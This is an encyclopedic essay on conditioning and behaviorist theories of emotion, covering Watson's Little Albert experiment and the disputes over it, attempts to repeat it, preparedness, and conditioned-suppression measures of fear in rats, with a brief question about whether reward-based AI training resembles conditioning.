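# Conditioned emotional responses in behaviorist psychology and the trained tendencies of AI

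## Conditioning, behaviorism and the question about AI

Conditioning is learning from regular relations between events, as when one event signals another or an action brings a certain consequence. Behaviorism is the school of psychology that mainly studied such learning and tried to explain behavior without appeal to the mind. Between about 1920 and 1960, behaviorists extended this kind of explanation to emotions. John B. Watson, the American psychologist who named the school, tried to show in an experiment on an infant known as Little Albert that people can learn a fear from experience. B. F. Skinner described an angry person as someone more likely than usual to act in certain ways. O. Hobart Mowrer treated fear, and later hope, as states that signals come to arouse. Companies now train AI systems partly by rewarding some outputs over others, which raises the questions of whether such training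 is conditioning and whether it could produce anything like an emotion.

### Classical and operant conditioning

Ivan Pavlov, a Russian physiologist, came to conditioning through his work on digestion. His dogs often salivated with nothing in their mouths, and at first he could not explain why. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner describes how Pavlov shut out stray sights, sounds and smells until this salivation largely disappeared, then deliberately built it up again by sounding a tone and putting food in the dog's mouth. After enough pairings, the tone alone made the dog salivate.

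This is classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, in which a neutral stimulus comes to evoke a response because it has signaled an event that matters to the animal. A stimulus is any event that acts on the animal, and a response is any piece of behavior. Here, food is the unconditioned stimulus, since it has its effect without training, and the tone is the conditioned stimulus. At the dentist, similarly, drilling hurts without any training, and the waiting room, the chair and the whine of the drill come before the pain often enough that they make the patient anxious by themselves.

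In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, the consequences of a response change how often the animal makes it. For example, someone phones a friend, enjoys the conversation, and then calls more often. Nothing forces the call the way food in the mouth forces saliva. Skinner demonstrated operant conditioning with a hungry pigeon. He sighted across the bird's head at a scale on the far wall, picked a height that the head seldom reached, and opened a food tray whenever the head rose above it. Within a minute or two, the head seldom dropped below that height. Skinner used the term "operant" for the whole class of movements that have the same effect, and he measured an operant's strength by its frequency. Researchers usually measure a classical response by its size and how quickly it follows the signal.

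Reinforcement, in the operant case, is any consequence that makes a response more frequent. It is positive when the response adds something, such as food. Negative reinforcement is the strengthening of a response by the removal or prevention of something aversive: a sleeper learns to hit the button that silences the alarm. People often confuse this with punishment, which is the reverse operation. Punishment follows a response with something aversive, or takes something good away, usually in the hope of making the response rarer. (Pavlov also used "reinforcement" for the food that followed his tone.)

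Skinner held that the only way to identify a reinforcer is to make an event depend on a response and see whether the response becomes more frequent. Asking people what rewards them is unreliable, and guessing from one's own tastes works only when the learner is similar. Calling something a reinforcer therefore describes only its effect on behavior, not whether the learner enjoys it, although the everyday word "reward" strongly suggests enjoyment.

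Extinction is the decline of a conditioned response when the signal or the response no longer brings its old outcome. If a friend stops answering the phone, for example, a person eventually stops calling. How long extinction takes depends on the history of reinforcement. Pigeons that had received food only now and then sometimes made as many as 10,000 further responses before they largely stopped. Extinction differs from forgetting because it requires the animal to respond and get nothing. Skinner reports that some pigeons still made many unreinforced responses six years after their last reinforced one. Extinction also doesn't seem to erase what the animal learned. After a rest, an extinguished response often comes back without new training, which is called spontaneous recovery. A patient who lost a fear of the dentist's drill during a run of painless appointments may feel some of it again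 at the next checkup.

Generalization is the spread of a trained response to stimuli or situations that were not part of the training. A child attacked by one dog may fear all dogs. Skinner describes a treatment that makes use of this. The parents give the child a puppy, which resembles the attacker too little to cause much fear, and any fear it does cause extinguishes gradually as the puppy grows.

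Classical conditioning can produce skilled movements as well as responses of the glands and internal organs. Skinner thought it mainly concerned the latter, and that skilled movement belonged to operant conditioning. Against this view, Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, cite experiments on the pigeon's peck at a lighted key, one of the two responses on which Skinner and his associates built their science. Brown and Jenkins lit the key and then delivered grain whatever the bird did, and 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials. Williams and Williams then made each peck cancel the grain for that trial. All ten birds trained this way from the start still began to peck, and nine kept pecking, so pairing the light with grain was enough to produce the response. An observer therefore cannot tell from how a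 response looks which kind of learning produced it. Lewon and Domjan also argue that any operant procedure contains signals that produce classical conditioning.

### What the behaviorists rejected

In the years before 1913, American psychologists defined their field as the science of consciousness but could not agree on what consciousness was. Their main method was introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own experience. Wozniak (1997) writes in *Commentary on "Psychology as the Behaviorist View It"* that data could not settle the disagreement because introspection used consciousness to study consciousness.

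In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, Watson (1913) attacked introspection for how it handled failed replications. Physicists blame the apparatus or the materials when a result fails to repeat, but psychologists blamed the observer for being untrained in introspection. Watson proposed to abandon introspection and make the prediction and control of behavior the goal of psychology. He showed how to rephrase questions accordingly, using the example of an animal that has learned to go to one of two colored lights for food. He replaced the unanswerable question of whether the animal sees red as a person does with the question of whether it responds to wavelength or to brightness, which a control experiment can test.

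Watson did not argue here that consciousness is unreal. On whether a world of pure experience would remain when behaviorists had finished, he wrote "I confess I do not know" and went no further into metaphysics. Later writers call this position methodological behaviorism, the view that science should confine itself to what more than one person can observe. In the same paper, though, he suggested that thinking is a set of tiny movements in the larynx, a claim about what the mind is that goes well beyond a rule of method. According to Wozniak, who traces objective studies of behavior back forty years before Watson, none of this was as new as its reputation suggests. Behaviorism also took more than a decade to gain much support.

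Skinner thought methodological behaviorism was a mistake. In a 1945 essay included in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*, he argued that its defenders had confused two distinctions, public versus private and physical versus mental. He accepted the first and rejected the second. A toothache is private because only one person has nerves in that tooth, but Skinner saw no reason to think it differs in kind from the pain of a hot stove. He called his view radical behaviorism. *A history of the term radical behaviorism* (1987) records that the label was first applied to Watson's position on consciousness.

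Skinner accepted that private events exist but denied that they explain much. In *Science and Human Behavior*, he gives the example of water deprivation causing thirst, which causes drinking. If each step reliably produces the next, then deprivation reliably produces drinking, and a scientist can study that relation directly. An explanation that stops at thirst doesn't show where the thirst came from. Often the only evidence for the thirst is the drinking itself, so mentioning thirst adds nothing. Skinner concluded that a private event is at best one link in a causal chain and usually not even that. He applied the same reasoning to anger and anxiety.

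The argument works well against explanations that invent an inner state to fit the behavior, but it is weaker against inner states that someone can measure independently, as Skinner partly conceded. He granted that direct information about an animal's thirst would let a scientist predict drinking without knowing the animal's history, and would be preferable for that reason. But he objected that such information was seldom if ever available and that nobody could set the inner state directly. Both were limits of the techniques of 1953. He added that outside causes would still need study even with better techniques, which seems right, but it doesn't make inner causes irrelevant.

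Other behaviorists included inner factors in their explanations. LeDoux (2014), in *Coming to terms with fear*, credits Edward Tolman with finding a way to do so without giving up behaviorism. Tolman's inner factors were psychological but not conscious, and he defined them entirely by the relation between what the experimenter does and what the animal does. Clark Hull borrowed the idea, but his inner factor was typically a physiological drive, such as hunger, and a response gained strength because it reduced the drive. Mowrer, who came from Hull's circle, later treated fear as a drive of this sort that an animal acquires by learning.

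Tolman and Hull used inner terms in two different ways, and the difference matters for every later claim about emotion. Suppose that rats drink more after a day without water, after salty food and after a spell in a hot room, and that in each case they also work harder at a lever that delivers water. A psychologist may say that these treatments increase thirst. If thirst is an intervening variable, the word is only shorthand for that pattern of relations, and using it adds no further claim about the rat. If thirst is a hypothetical construct, the word names a real state inside the rat, for example a raised concentration of salts in its body fluids that acts on its brain, and researchers could look for that state and fail to find it. Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl drew this contrast in 1948. In the definition quoted in the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, terms for hypothetical constructs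 are "not wholly reducible to empirical terms" and so carry "surplus meaning".

Surplus meaning is acceptable if evidence eventually supports it. It causes trouble when a technical term is also an ordinary word, because people assume the ordinary meaning without examining it. LeDoux thinks this happened with "fear". He wrote to four researchers who had worked on the subject (Robert Rescorla, Bruce Overmier, Donald Levis and Michael Fanselow), and each replied that he had not meant a conscious feeling. But the phrase "frightened rat" appeared in their field's literature, and most readers would take it to mean a rat that feels afraid.

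### Procedure, process and product

"Conditioning" has a similar ambiguity. It can mean a procedure, such as pairing a tone with food or delivering food after a peck. It can also mean the process that the procedure starts inside the learner, or the product, which is the resulting tendency, such as salivating at the tone. Jozefowiez (2014), in *The Many Faces of Pavlovian Conditioning*, finds all three uses in the research literature and shows one review article switching between them within a few paragraphs. De Houwer (2007), in *A Conceptual and Theoretical Analysis of Evaluative Conditioning*, illustrates nearly the same division with an advertisement. Showing the Coca-Cola brand beside smiling people is a procedure. If viewers come to like the brand more because of the pairing, that is the product, which De Houwer calls the "effect". The claim that they like it more because an automatic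 link forms in memory between the brand and the smiles is a theory about process, and it could be false even if the advertisement works.

Patients with brain damage show that one conditioning procedure can work through different processes in different learners and leave them with different products. In a 1995 experiment that both Jozefowiez and LeDoux discuss, Bechara and colleagues conditioned people by presenting a signal before something unpleasant. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure that memory for facts and events depends on, reacted emotionally to the signal but could not say what it had been paired with. Patients with damage to the amygdala, a structure that controls bodily reactions to threat, could describe the pairing, but their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal, showed no reaction to the signal. In a healthy person both processes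 run together, so an observer would not suspect that there were two.

Jozefowiez argues that this is the normal situation. Learning about rewards draws on the brain's dopamine neurons, learning about threats on the amygdala, and learning to blink before a puff of air on the cerebellum. The best interval between signal and event ranges from milliseconds for the blink to hours for an aversion to food that caused illness. Yet all these kinds of learning respond to the same variables, such as the number of pairings and how reliably the signal predicts the event, and psychologists have often taken that as a sign of one shared mechanism. Jozefowiez replies that anything that has to predict events will be sensitive to those variables, just as fish and dolphins have similar shapes because both move through water. A reductionist can answer that all these kinds of learning consist of strengthening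 connections between neurons. Jozefowiez accepts that conditioning probably relies on such strengthening but points to mismatches. For instance, longer gaps between trials improve conditioning but impair the best-studied form of strengthening.

Inferring the procedure from the product is no safer. De Houwer notes that when someone dislikes spiders, it is hard to know whether spiders were ever paired with anything bad. The dislike may be partly genetic.

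Some psychologists prefer a definition of learning that doesn't specify the process behind it. *What is learning?* (2013) defines learning as changes in an organism's behavior that result from regularities in its environment. A trained system meets this definition fairly easily if "organism" is stretched to include computer programs, but meeting it would not show how the system learns.

The behaviorist accounts of emotion raise two questions. The first is whether training sets up fears, angers and hopes in the way Watson, Skinner and Mowrer described, and how much of an emotion remains unexplained once a psychologist has accounted for the reaction, the tendency or the anticipatory state. The second is whether the reward-based training of AI systems repeats conditioning as a procedure, a process or a product. The answer may well differ for each. An engineer who rewards some outputs and not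 others could be following something close to Skinner's procedure while the learning inside the machine has little in common with a pigeon's. If the finished system shows a tendency that looks like fear or anger, the rewards may have put it there, or it may have some other source, as a dislike of spiders can.

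## 1913–1934: Watson's conditioned fear and the disputed case of Little Albert

Watson announced behaviorism in 1913, before he had taken up conditioning. Harris (1979), in *Whatever Happened to Little Albert?*, dates Watson's interest in conditioning to late 1914, when he read a French edition of a book by the Russian Vladimir Bekhterev. In 1915, his experience of conditioning was limited to that book and a few simple studies with his student Karl Lashley, but by 1916 he was arguing in print that it could cause phobias, tics and hysterical symptoms.

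In 1917, Watson and J. J. B. Morgan proposed that infants start with only three emotional patterns (fear, rage and love), which only a few physical events set off. A loud sound or a sudden loss of support produces fear, restraint produces rage, and stroking or rocking produces love. They argued that anything else that stirs emotion in an adult does so because of conditioning. Lightning, for example, would not frighten an infant at first, but because thunder follows it, the flash would eventually become frightening by itself. Watson and Morgan began testing infants with laboratory versions of thunder and lightning. They hoped for a standard procedure for "bringing the human emotions under experimental control", but Watson apparently still had no reliable one in early 1919.

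At that point, the theory rested mostly on the argument that some simple process must add emotional triggers, since infants have three emotions with a handful of triggers and adults react emotionally to thousands of things. Conditioning could be that process, but some fears might also appear as a child matures, without any pairing, and a child might pick up others by watching frightened adults. Watson and Rayner (1920), in *Conditioned Emotional Reactions*, admitted that the 1917 paper had lacked adequate experimental evidence, which their own experiment was meant to supply.

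### The experiment on Albert B.

Watson and his graduate assistant, Rosalie Rayner, called the infant in their experiment Albert B. He lived in the Harriet Lane Home, a children's hospital at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, where his mother worked as a wet nurse. They picked him largely because he was placid and hardly ever cried, and they reasoned that the experiment would do such a child relatively little harm.

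When Albert was about nine months old, Watson and Rayner showed him a white rat, a rabbit, a dog, a monkey, masks, cotton wool and burning newspapers. He mostly reached out to handle things and showed no fear. When he was 8 months and 26 days old, they tested him with noise. One experimenter held his attention with a moving hand while the other struck a four-foot steel bar behind him with a hammer. At the first blow he started violently, caught his breath and raised his arms. At the second his lips also trembled, and at the third he burst into tears. They also tested the theory's other inborn trigger for fear, a sudden loss of support, by jerking the blanket he was lying on. Many attempts failed to frighten him, and they supposed he was already too old for it.

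Watson and Rayner began conditioning Albert when he was 11 months and 3 days old, after repeating the earlier tests and again finding no fear. They took the rat from a basket, and just as Albert's hand touched it, one of them struck the bar behind his head. He fell forward and buried his face in the mattress. When they did it again, he whimpered, and they stopped for a week. At the next session, he reached for the rat hesitantly and pulled his hand back when it nosed him. Five more pairings followed that day, bringing the total to seven. When the rat then appeared without the noise, he cried at once and crawled away so fast that they barely caught him before he reached the edge of the table.

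Five days later, Albert still whimpered at the rat and scurried away from it. He also cried at the rabbit, the dog (less violently) and a sealskin coat. He avoided touching cotton wool at first but gradually became less reluctant. He rejected a Santa Claus mask and Watson's hair, but played happily with the hair of two other observers. Between tests, the experimenters gave him his wooden blocks, and he always played with them as usual.

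Most summaries leave out the later pairings. By the tenth day Albert's reaction to the rat had weakened, and he leaned away from it without crying. Watson and Rayner decided to "freshen up the reaction" by pairing the rat with the noise again. Afterwards he crawled away from the rat again, but he gurgled and cooed as he went. They then struck the bar once while he was touching the rabbit and once as the dog touched him. Because each animal had now been paired with the noise, any later reaction to the rabbit or the dog was no longer clear evidence that fear had spread from the rat.

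The same day, Watson and Rayner moved Albert from the small testing room to a large lecture room to see whether the fear would carry over. There he raised his hands at the rat but showed no sudden fear, and he reacted only slightly to the rabbit. The dog made him cry. Watson and Rayner paired the rat with the noise again, and his reactions to the rat and the rabbit grew stronger. Then the dog, which had been quiet, barked three times about six inches from his face. Albert wailed, and the barking frightened the adults too.

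The last tests came 31 days later. Albert sat still while the rat crawled towards him. When it touched his hand he drew back, and when it climbed onto his chest he fretted and covered his eyes. He did not avoid the rabbit at first, but then he pushed it away with his feet. About a minute later he reached out and handled its ear. The coat and the dog made him cry, as did the mask once the experimenters had forced his hand onto it. Whenever he got his thumb into his mouth, he stopped reacting to all of them. While filming, Watson and Rayner repeatedly had to pull the thumb out before they could get the fear response.

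### What the notes can answer

Watson and Rayner asked whether pairing an animal with a loud noise could make an infant fear the animal, whether the fear would transfer to other things, how long it would last, and how an experimenter might remove it.

Albert clearly behaved differently towards the rat after the seven pairings of the rat with a loud noise, but the cause of the change is less clear. A baby who has just heard several violent bangs might shrink from any lively thing, whether or not it came with the bangs. To rule this out, the experimenters could have paired the noise with one new animal and not with another, or given a second infant the same noises at other times. Their only comparison was with Albert's toy blocks. His willingness to play with these proves little, because they were familiar and the experimenters used them to calm him and kept them out of sight during the pairings.

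The procedure also mixed two kinds of learning. The first two times, the noise came just as Albert touched the rat, which amounts to punishing him for reaching. That could make a child reluctant to touch an animal without making him afraid of the sight of it. Punishment can't be the whole explanation, though, because Harris counts at least four pairings in which the noise did not depend on anything Albert did.

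The session on the fifth day gives some support for transfer. Albert cried at the rabbit and the dog, though he had earlier shown no fear of either and neither had yet been paired with the noise. But that session can't show whether his fear had spread to furry things, animals or anything new. The experimenters didn't offer him an unfamiliar, hairless object that he had previously accepted. His response to people's hair is also hard to interpret, because Watson was present for the noises and Albert may have become wary of Watson himself.

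Watson and Rayner concluded that conditioned emotional responses "persist and modify personality throughout life", but their notes don't support this. Albert's reaction to the rat faded noticeably within ten days, and the test 31 days later followed two extra pairings with the rat and one each with the rabbit and the dog. In that test he was still somewhat wary but also curious, and there were no later tests.

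The experiment did not address the fourth question, because Albert left the hospital on the day of the last tests. Watson and Rayner listed methods they would have tried to remove his fear: showing him the feared objects until he got used to them, pairing the objects with food or with stimulation of the skin and sex organs, and encouraging him to imitate someone handling them.

Watson and Rayner knew a month in advance that Albert would be leaving. They gave his departure as the reason they could not wait longer before the final tests, and they spent that month waiting to see whether his fear would last instead of trying to remove it. They had hesitated before starting, but reassured themselves that a child would pick up such fears at home anyway. This is a poor justification for deliberately frightening an infant who had nothing to gain from the experiment. The American Psychological Association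 did not adopt a formal ethics code until 1953. By contrast, in *Vicarious conditioned fear acquisition and extinction in child–parent dyads* (2020), researchers told children that they might receive an annoying but painless shock, and then never delivered one.

### How the story changed

Harris found that most of the psychology textbooks he surveyed got the experiment wrong. Authors mistakenly claimed that Albert feared a cat, a white glove, a man's beard, a teddy bear, and an aunt who wore fur, and several claimed that Watson cured him. *Nabywanie reakcji emocjonalnych* (Bąbel, Bajcar and Ziółkowska, 2013) reports similar errors in Polish textbooks. Some replaced the steel bar with a gong, and in one, Albert owned a white rat that he loved.

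The rabbit was dark gray or brown and the coat was black, but Albert is often wrongly said to have come to fear everything white and furry. This error makes the case a neater example of generalization, since it suggests that the fear spread according to how closely each object resembled the rat. *Exposure Therapy for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, a 2020 review, still describes Albert as afraid of "white fluffy objects".

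Watson was partly responsible. In a 1921 retelling, he left out the session in which he had paired the noise with the rabbit and the dog, so the later reactions to them looked like strong generalization. In a 1928 book, he began the story with the rabbit, which made the fear of the rat look like the generalized one. He had also expected this kind of result, writing in May 1919 that once one animal has frightened a child, any moving furry animal may do so afterwards. *Finding Little Albert* (Beck, Levinson and Irons, 2009) dates the first filming of Albert to around December 1919, so the prediction seems to have come first. The people who judged whether Albert looked afraid therefore probably knew what Watson hoped to see.

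Harris concluded that the results were "interesting but uninterpretable". The historian Franz Samelson criticized the study in 1980, and later writers cite both men for the view that Watson and Rayner may have greatly exaggerated how well their procedure worked. "Uninterpretable" is fair for most of the later results, but it seems slightly too strong for the first week, when a child who had reached for a rat began to crawl away from it.

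### Who Albert was

For decades nobody knew what had happened to the child. Beck and colleagues looked for his mother in the 1920 census of hospital residents. It listed three "foster mothers", a term that could cover wet nurses. One of them, Arvilla Merritte, had given birth to a son, Douglas, on March 9, 1919, which made him exactly the right age if filming began on December 5. They found no evidence that another, Pearl Barger, had a baby. They concluded that Albert was Douglas, who died in 1925 after developing hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid in the brain.

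Soon after Albert was identified as Douglas, Fridlund, Goldie and colleagues (2012) argued in *Little Albert*, based on Watson's film, that the child had substantial neurological deficits. They had also learned that Douglas was ill from soon after birth, and they alleged that Watson very likely knew this and hid it. If they were right, the experiment would provide little evidence about healthy infants, and Watson would have lied about his subject.

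Powell, Digdon and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting the Record on Watson, Rayner, and Little Albert*, found that Pearl Barger did have a baby. They traced him through a family history and obtained his hospital file, which gave his name as Albert Barger. He was born within a day of Douglas. He left the hospital at 12 months and 21 days, the exact age Watson and Rayner reported for Little Albert, while Douglas was six days younger when he left. Watson and Rayner gave Little Albert's weight at nine months as 21 pounds. At about that age, Albert Barger weighed just under 22 pounds and Douglas weighed about 15.

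The film doesn't clearly show a sick child either. Albert appears for five minutes in total, in 34 silent, blurry clips. Powell and colleagues point out that he picks up a small marble between finger and thumb, while doctors repeatedly noted that Douglas seemed unable to see. They also doubt that anyone can diagnose an infant from such footage. In one study, a pediatrician who watched films of 15 normal infants judged eight to be autistic.

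Some details still don't fit Albert Barger. Watson later wrote that an out-of-town family had adopted Albert, but Barger seems to have grown up with his mother. Fridlund, Beck and colleagues still argued for Merritte in *The case for Douglas Merritte* (2020). But Barger's name, weight and date of departure make him much more likely than Merritte to have been Albert.

Barger died in 2007. Powell and colleagues had predicted that the real Albert would have no lasting fear of animals, so they were surprised when Barger's niece said that he disliked animals, especially dogs, and that his relatives shut their dogs in another room when he visited. But he had told her that the dislike began when he saw his own dog killed in an accident. It was also more distaste than terror. His adult life therefore doesn't show whether the conditioning lasted.

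There is also some doubt about whether the conditioning worked. HowStuffWorks' *Why the Little Albert Experiment Could Never Happen Today* describes a 2021 re-examination of the film, which found the procedure "largely ineffective" and suggested that other influences may have caused Albert's "weak signs of distress." The written notes describe much stronger reactions, and the film can't disprove them because it contains only selected short clips. But the notes come from the two people with the most invested in the result.

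### Attempts to repeat it, and the case of Peter

Other psychologists soon tried to condition fear in children, and most failed. In 1929, Horace English reported pairing a wooden duck with a noise in more than fifty trials. The child gave one look that might have been worried. In 1934, Elsie Bregman reported that she had failed to make any of 15 infants afraid of wooden and cloth objects by pairing the objects with a disagreeable noise. C. W. Valentine produced only a weak, short-lived fear of a live caterpillar in a one-year-old.

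These failures count against different parts of Watson's theory. English explained his result by saying that "the noise failed to evoke fear". If the noise doesn't frighten the child, there is no fear to condition to the duck, so English didn't really test conditioning. His result did undermine the claim that loud noise is a dependable inborn trigger of fear. Valentine likewise found little sign in everyday observation that infants fear loud noises. Together with Albert's indifference to losing support, this evidence weakens the theory's list of inborn fears more than its account of learning. Bregman's result is more damaging to the account of learning, although a disagreeable noise isn't necessarily frightening.

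In 1930, Harold Jones got a better result with a different unconditioned stimulus, a mild electric current. He used lights and sounds to signal the current to an infant, and they came to produce a lasting change in the infant's skin conductance. Skin conductance is a more objective measure than an observer's opinion that a baby looks scared, but it doesn't distinguish fear from other kinds of arousal.

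Mary Cover Jones, working under Watson's supervision, studied how to remove fears. She treated a boy known as Peter, who was already afraid of a white rat, a rabbit, a fur coat, a feathered hat and cotton wool, though nobody had conditioned him. In 1924, she reported that his fear was gone. She had used three of the approaches that Watson and Rayner had listed for Albert. She exposed Peter to what he feared, had him watch other children play calmly with the rabbit, and gave him food he liked while the rabbit was in the room, moving the rabbit closer as he tolerated it. Pairing a feared thing with something pleasant is called counterconditioning, and Joseph Wolpe later built systematic desensitization on a similar idea.

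Jones's work probably did more good than the experiment on Albert, but it has similar limits as evidence. She combined several methods on one child, so we can't tell from his recovery which of them mattered. Curing a fear by training also doesn't show that training caused it, just as relieving a headache with a painkiller doesn't show that a lack of painkillers caused the headache.

### Fears that are easier to learn

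Watson's theory implied that people should learn to fear any neutral object about as easily as any other if it comes with something frightening. In 1971, Martin Seligman proposed instead that evolution has prepared people to learn some fears quickly. This would explain why phobias of animals, heights and water are common even though most people meet other dangers more often. An animal can also be poorly prepared to learn an association. Rats, for instance, easily learn to avoid a taste that came before illness but hardly learn to avoid one that came before a shock to the feet.

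Albert's case is no evidence for preparedness. Harris showed that Seligman had the facts wrong when he used Albert as an example of a prepared fear. Seligman wrote that Albert's conditioning took two trials, when the full reaction took seven, and that the fear did not extinguish readily, which nobody had tested. He also wrote that English's wooden duck resisted conditioning because it was a poorly prepared object, although English had attributed the failure to the noise. Better evidence for preparedness came from experiments designed to test it. Arne Öhman and colleagues conditioned adults in 1975 and found that fear of common phobic objects could form in a single trial and resisted extinction.

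Susan Mineka and Michael Cook tested the idea on rhesus monkeys, whose experience they could control. Monkeys raised in a laboratory were not afraid of snakes, but many became afraid after watching another monkey panic at one. Mineka and Cook then edited videotapes so that the same panicking monkey seemed to be reacting to either a toy snake or flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake tape learned to fear the toy snake, but those that watched the flower tape did not learn to fear flowers. Since the frightened monkey behaved the same way on both tapes, the difference must lie in what the observers were ready to learn. Mineka and Cook also found that watching a calm monkey first could protect an observer from acquiring the fear.

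These experiments revise Watson's theory by showing that some signals become frightening far more easily than others, and that another animal's fear can take the place of the painful event. People also learn fears from warnings. Bąbel and colleagues note that when researchers asked adults how their specific fears began, most named a traumatic event, whereas children more often named indirect sources. Such memories are not very reliable, but they make it unlikely that direct pairing accounts for every fear.

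It is also hard to condition someone to fear an object they have encountered many times without harm, an effect called latent inhibition. A child who has played safely with dogs for years may recover quickly from a bite that would leave another child afraid of dogs for a long time.

### Is emotion a conditioned reflex?

Watson was right that experience can attach fear reactions to harmless things, though a century of experiments supports this much better than the Albert case does. *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats* (2022) describes the standard result: after a signal has been paired with an electric shock, the signal alone makes rodents freeze and raises skin conductance in people. The same research moved theorists from the early view that two events only have to occur close together to the modern view that the first must carry information about the second. For example,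 a tone that sounds before every shock is a poor predictor of shock if shocks are just as common without it.

The word "reflex" is harder to defend. Albert did not respond to the rat as he had to the noise, although in the simplest account of conditioning the response would transfer, as a dog's salivation transfers from food to a tone. The noise made him start, catch his breath and fall over. When he saw the rat, he turned away, crawled off, held up his hands or covered his eyes, depending on where it was and how close. When he had his thumb in his mouth, he did none of these things. This looks more like a change in his general state, which could lead to different actions, than like one reflex with a new trigger. Watson and Rayner also referred to a state when they explained the effect of the thumb, because they thought that the stimulation of love blocks fear.

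An experiment on one child also can't show how often such conditioning succeeds, or whether an infant with a different temperament would have reacted more strongly or not at all. Watson and Rayner guessed that a less placid infant would have kept the fear at full strength, but they never repeated the experiment on anyone else.

The largest gap is between the experiment and the theory it was supposed to support. Watson and Morgan had tried to explain all of adult emotional life, but Watson and Rayner conditioned only fear, and they were not certain that rage was inborn. John Dashiell, in *Are There Any Native Emotions?* (1928), complained that writers had long used words like "anger" and "fear" as though each named a distinct function. Even if the three original emotions were real, conditioning of the kind Albert went through only gives an old reaction a new trigger. It might explain why a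 man is afraid of rats, but not how someone who started with fear, rage and love could come to feel embarrassed. Calling embarrassment a "compound" of the three doesn't explain it either.

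## 1941–1970: Conditioned suppression as a measure of fear

Watson and Rayner judged Albert's fear by how he reacted to the rat, but his reactions varied from one test to the next. In 1941, William Estes and B. F. Skinner published a way to measure fear without deciding which reactions count. In "Some Quantitative Properties of Anxiety", they had rats press a lever steadily for food, sounded a tone that had come before electric shocks, and measured how much less the rats pressed during the tone. Pressing the lever had no effect on the tone or the shock. Similarly, someone waiting for a medical result may reread the same page several times because worry interferes with reading, even though the reading has nothing to do with the result.

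Estes and Skinner called the state anxiety. *The Effects of US Intensity on the Conditioned Emotional Response* (Annau, 1960) quotes their two defining features: anxiety is an emotional state somewhat like fear, and the event mainly responsible for it is still to come. A shock that hasn't happened yet can't cause anything, so they attributed the anxiety to the tone, which acts on the rat because of earlier pairings with shock. They could then measure anxiety by its effect on lever pressing and make no claim about what the rat felt. Skinner later broadened this idea into an account of emotions as predispositions, which are simultaneous changes in the likelihood of many behaviors.

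### The 1941 experiment

Estes and Skinner trained 24 hungry rats to press a lever for food that became available every four minutes. The rats spent an hour a day in the box for two weeks, until they pressed at a steady rate. Then, twice an hour, a tone sounded for three minutes and ended with a shock through the floor, which the rats could neither avoid nor escape. After six days, Estes and Skinner lengthened the tone to five minutes and gave it once a day for two more days. Food was available on the same schedule throughout, so a rat gained nothing by stopping.

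In the first hour, the rats pressed during the tone at 1.2 times their rate over the same period in control sessions. By the eighth hour, this had fallen to 0.3. The paper doesn't give the strength of the shock, but Derek Blackman, in *Conditioned Suppression and the Effects of Classical Conditioning on Operant Behavior*, infers that it was fairly mild, because the first shocks caused no noticeable disturbance. The drop in pressing, which psychologists now call conditioned suppression, developed only as the pairings accumulated.

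After each shock, the rats pressed slowly for a short time and then faster than usual, until their total reached what it would have been without the tone. The tone therefore seems to have postponed the pressing without weakening the habit.

To extinguish the effect, Estes and Skinner turned the tone on at the usual point in the hour and left it on without giving a shock. The rats took 8.6 minutes on average to return to normal pressing, and a somewhat less hungry group took 9.1 minutes. The next day, the tone suppressed pressing almost as much as before, a clear case of spontaneous recovery. In another test, Estes and Skinner stopped delivering food. The rats gradually gave up pressing, but this did not extinguish the anxiety.

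Some of the rats must have learned something about the tone itself, not just that pressing was punished. They were so well fed during the pairings that they hardly pressed, so shocks rarely followed a press. When Estes and Skinner later made these rats hungry enough to press, the tone suppressed their pressing as much as it did in the other rats. This is evidence against the explanation that the shocks punished pressing, which would require no emotion because a rat that happened to press just before a shock might learn not to press when it heard the tone.

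These rats still pressed occasionally, so the shocks could have accidentally punished a few presses. Howard Hunt and Joseph Brady later ruled this out by pairing a clicking noise with shock in a separate box that had no lever. After eight pairings, most rats stopped pressing when they heard the clicks in the usual box.

### The suppression ratio

Rats press at very different speeds, so a raw count of presses during the signal doesn't show how much the signal changed. Most researchers therefore report a ratio. The most common version, which Annau credits to his supervisor, Leon Kamin, is

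**suppression ratio = B / (A + B)**

where A is the number of responses in a period just before the signal and B is the number during the signal, over an equal length of time. If a rat presses 40 times in the three minutes before a tone and 10 times in the three minutes of the tone, its ratio is 10 / (40 + 10) = 0.20. A rat that stops completely scores 0, and a rat that takes no notice of the signal scores 0.50. Scores above 0.50 mean that it pressed more during the signal.

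The scale is nonlinear, so a rat that presses at half its usual speed scores 0.33 rather than 0.25, the midpoint between no change and complete suppression. Estes and Skinner used a different measure, the rate during the tone divided by the rate in control sessions. With their control rate as A, their final figure of 0.3 converts to 0.3 / (1.0 + 0.3), or about 0.23, and their starting figure of 1.2 converts to about 0.55.

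Other researchers have used other formulas, and on some of them a high score means more fear. Chu, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *A fear conditioned cue orchestrates a suite of behaviors in rats*, for example, use a ratio that rises to 1 when the animal stops completely. The same rat gets four different scores:

| Formula | Used by | Complete suppression | No change | 40 presses before, 10 during |
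|---|---|---|---|---|
| B / (A + B) | Kamin; Annau | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B / A | Stein, Sidman and Brady | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| (B − A) / A | Hunt and Brady | −1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| (A − B) / (A + B) | Chu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

### Stronger shocks, more suppression

According to Annau, psychologists largely ignored the method for ten years, until Hunt and Brady revived it in 1951 to study a psychiatric treatment. They gave 21 electroconvulsive shocks over a week to rats that had learned to fear a signal. Afterward, during the signal, the rats pressed the lever normally and no longer defecated. A month later, both the suppression and the defecation had returned. By the time of this study, researchers were calling the effect the conditioned emotional response, and many used it to measure anxiety without studying the effect itself.

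Annau did check. He divided 40 rats into five groups that differed only in the strength of the shock. Each rat heard a three-minute noise four times in a two-hour session, and each noise ended with a half-second shock. This went on for ten days, followed by up to ten days of the noise alone. Over the last five days of pairings, the average ratios were:

| Shock (milliamperes) | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.55 | 2.91 |
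|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean suppression ratio | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

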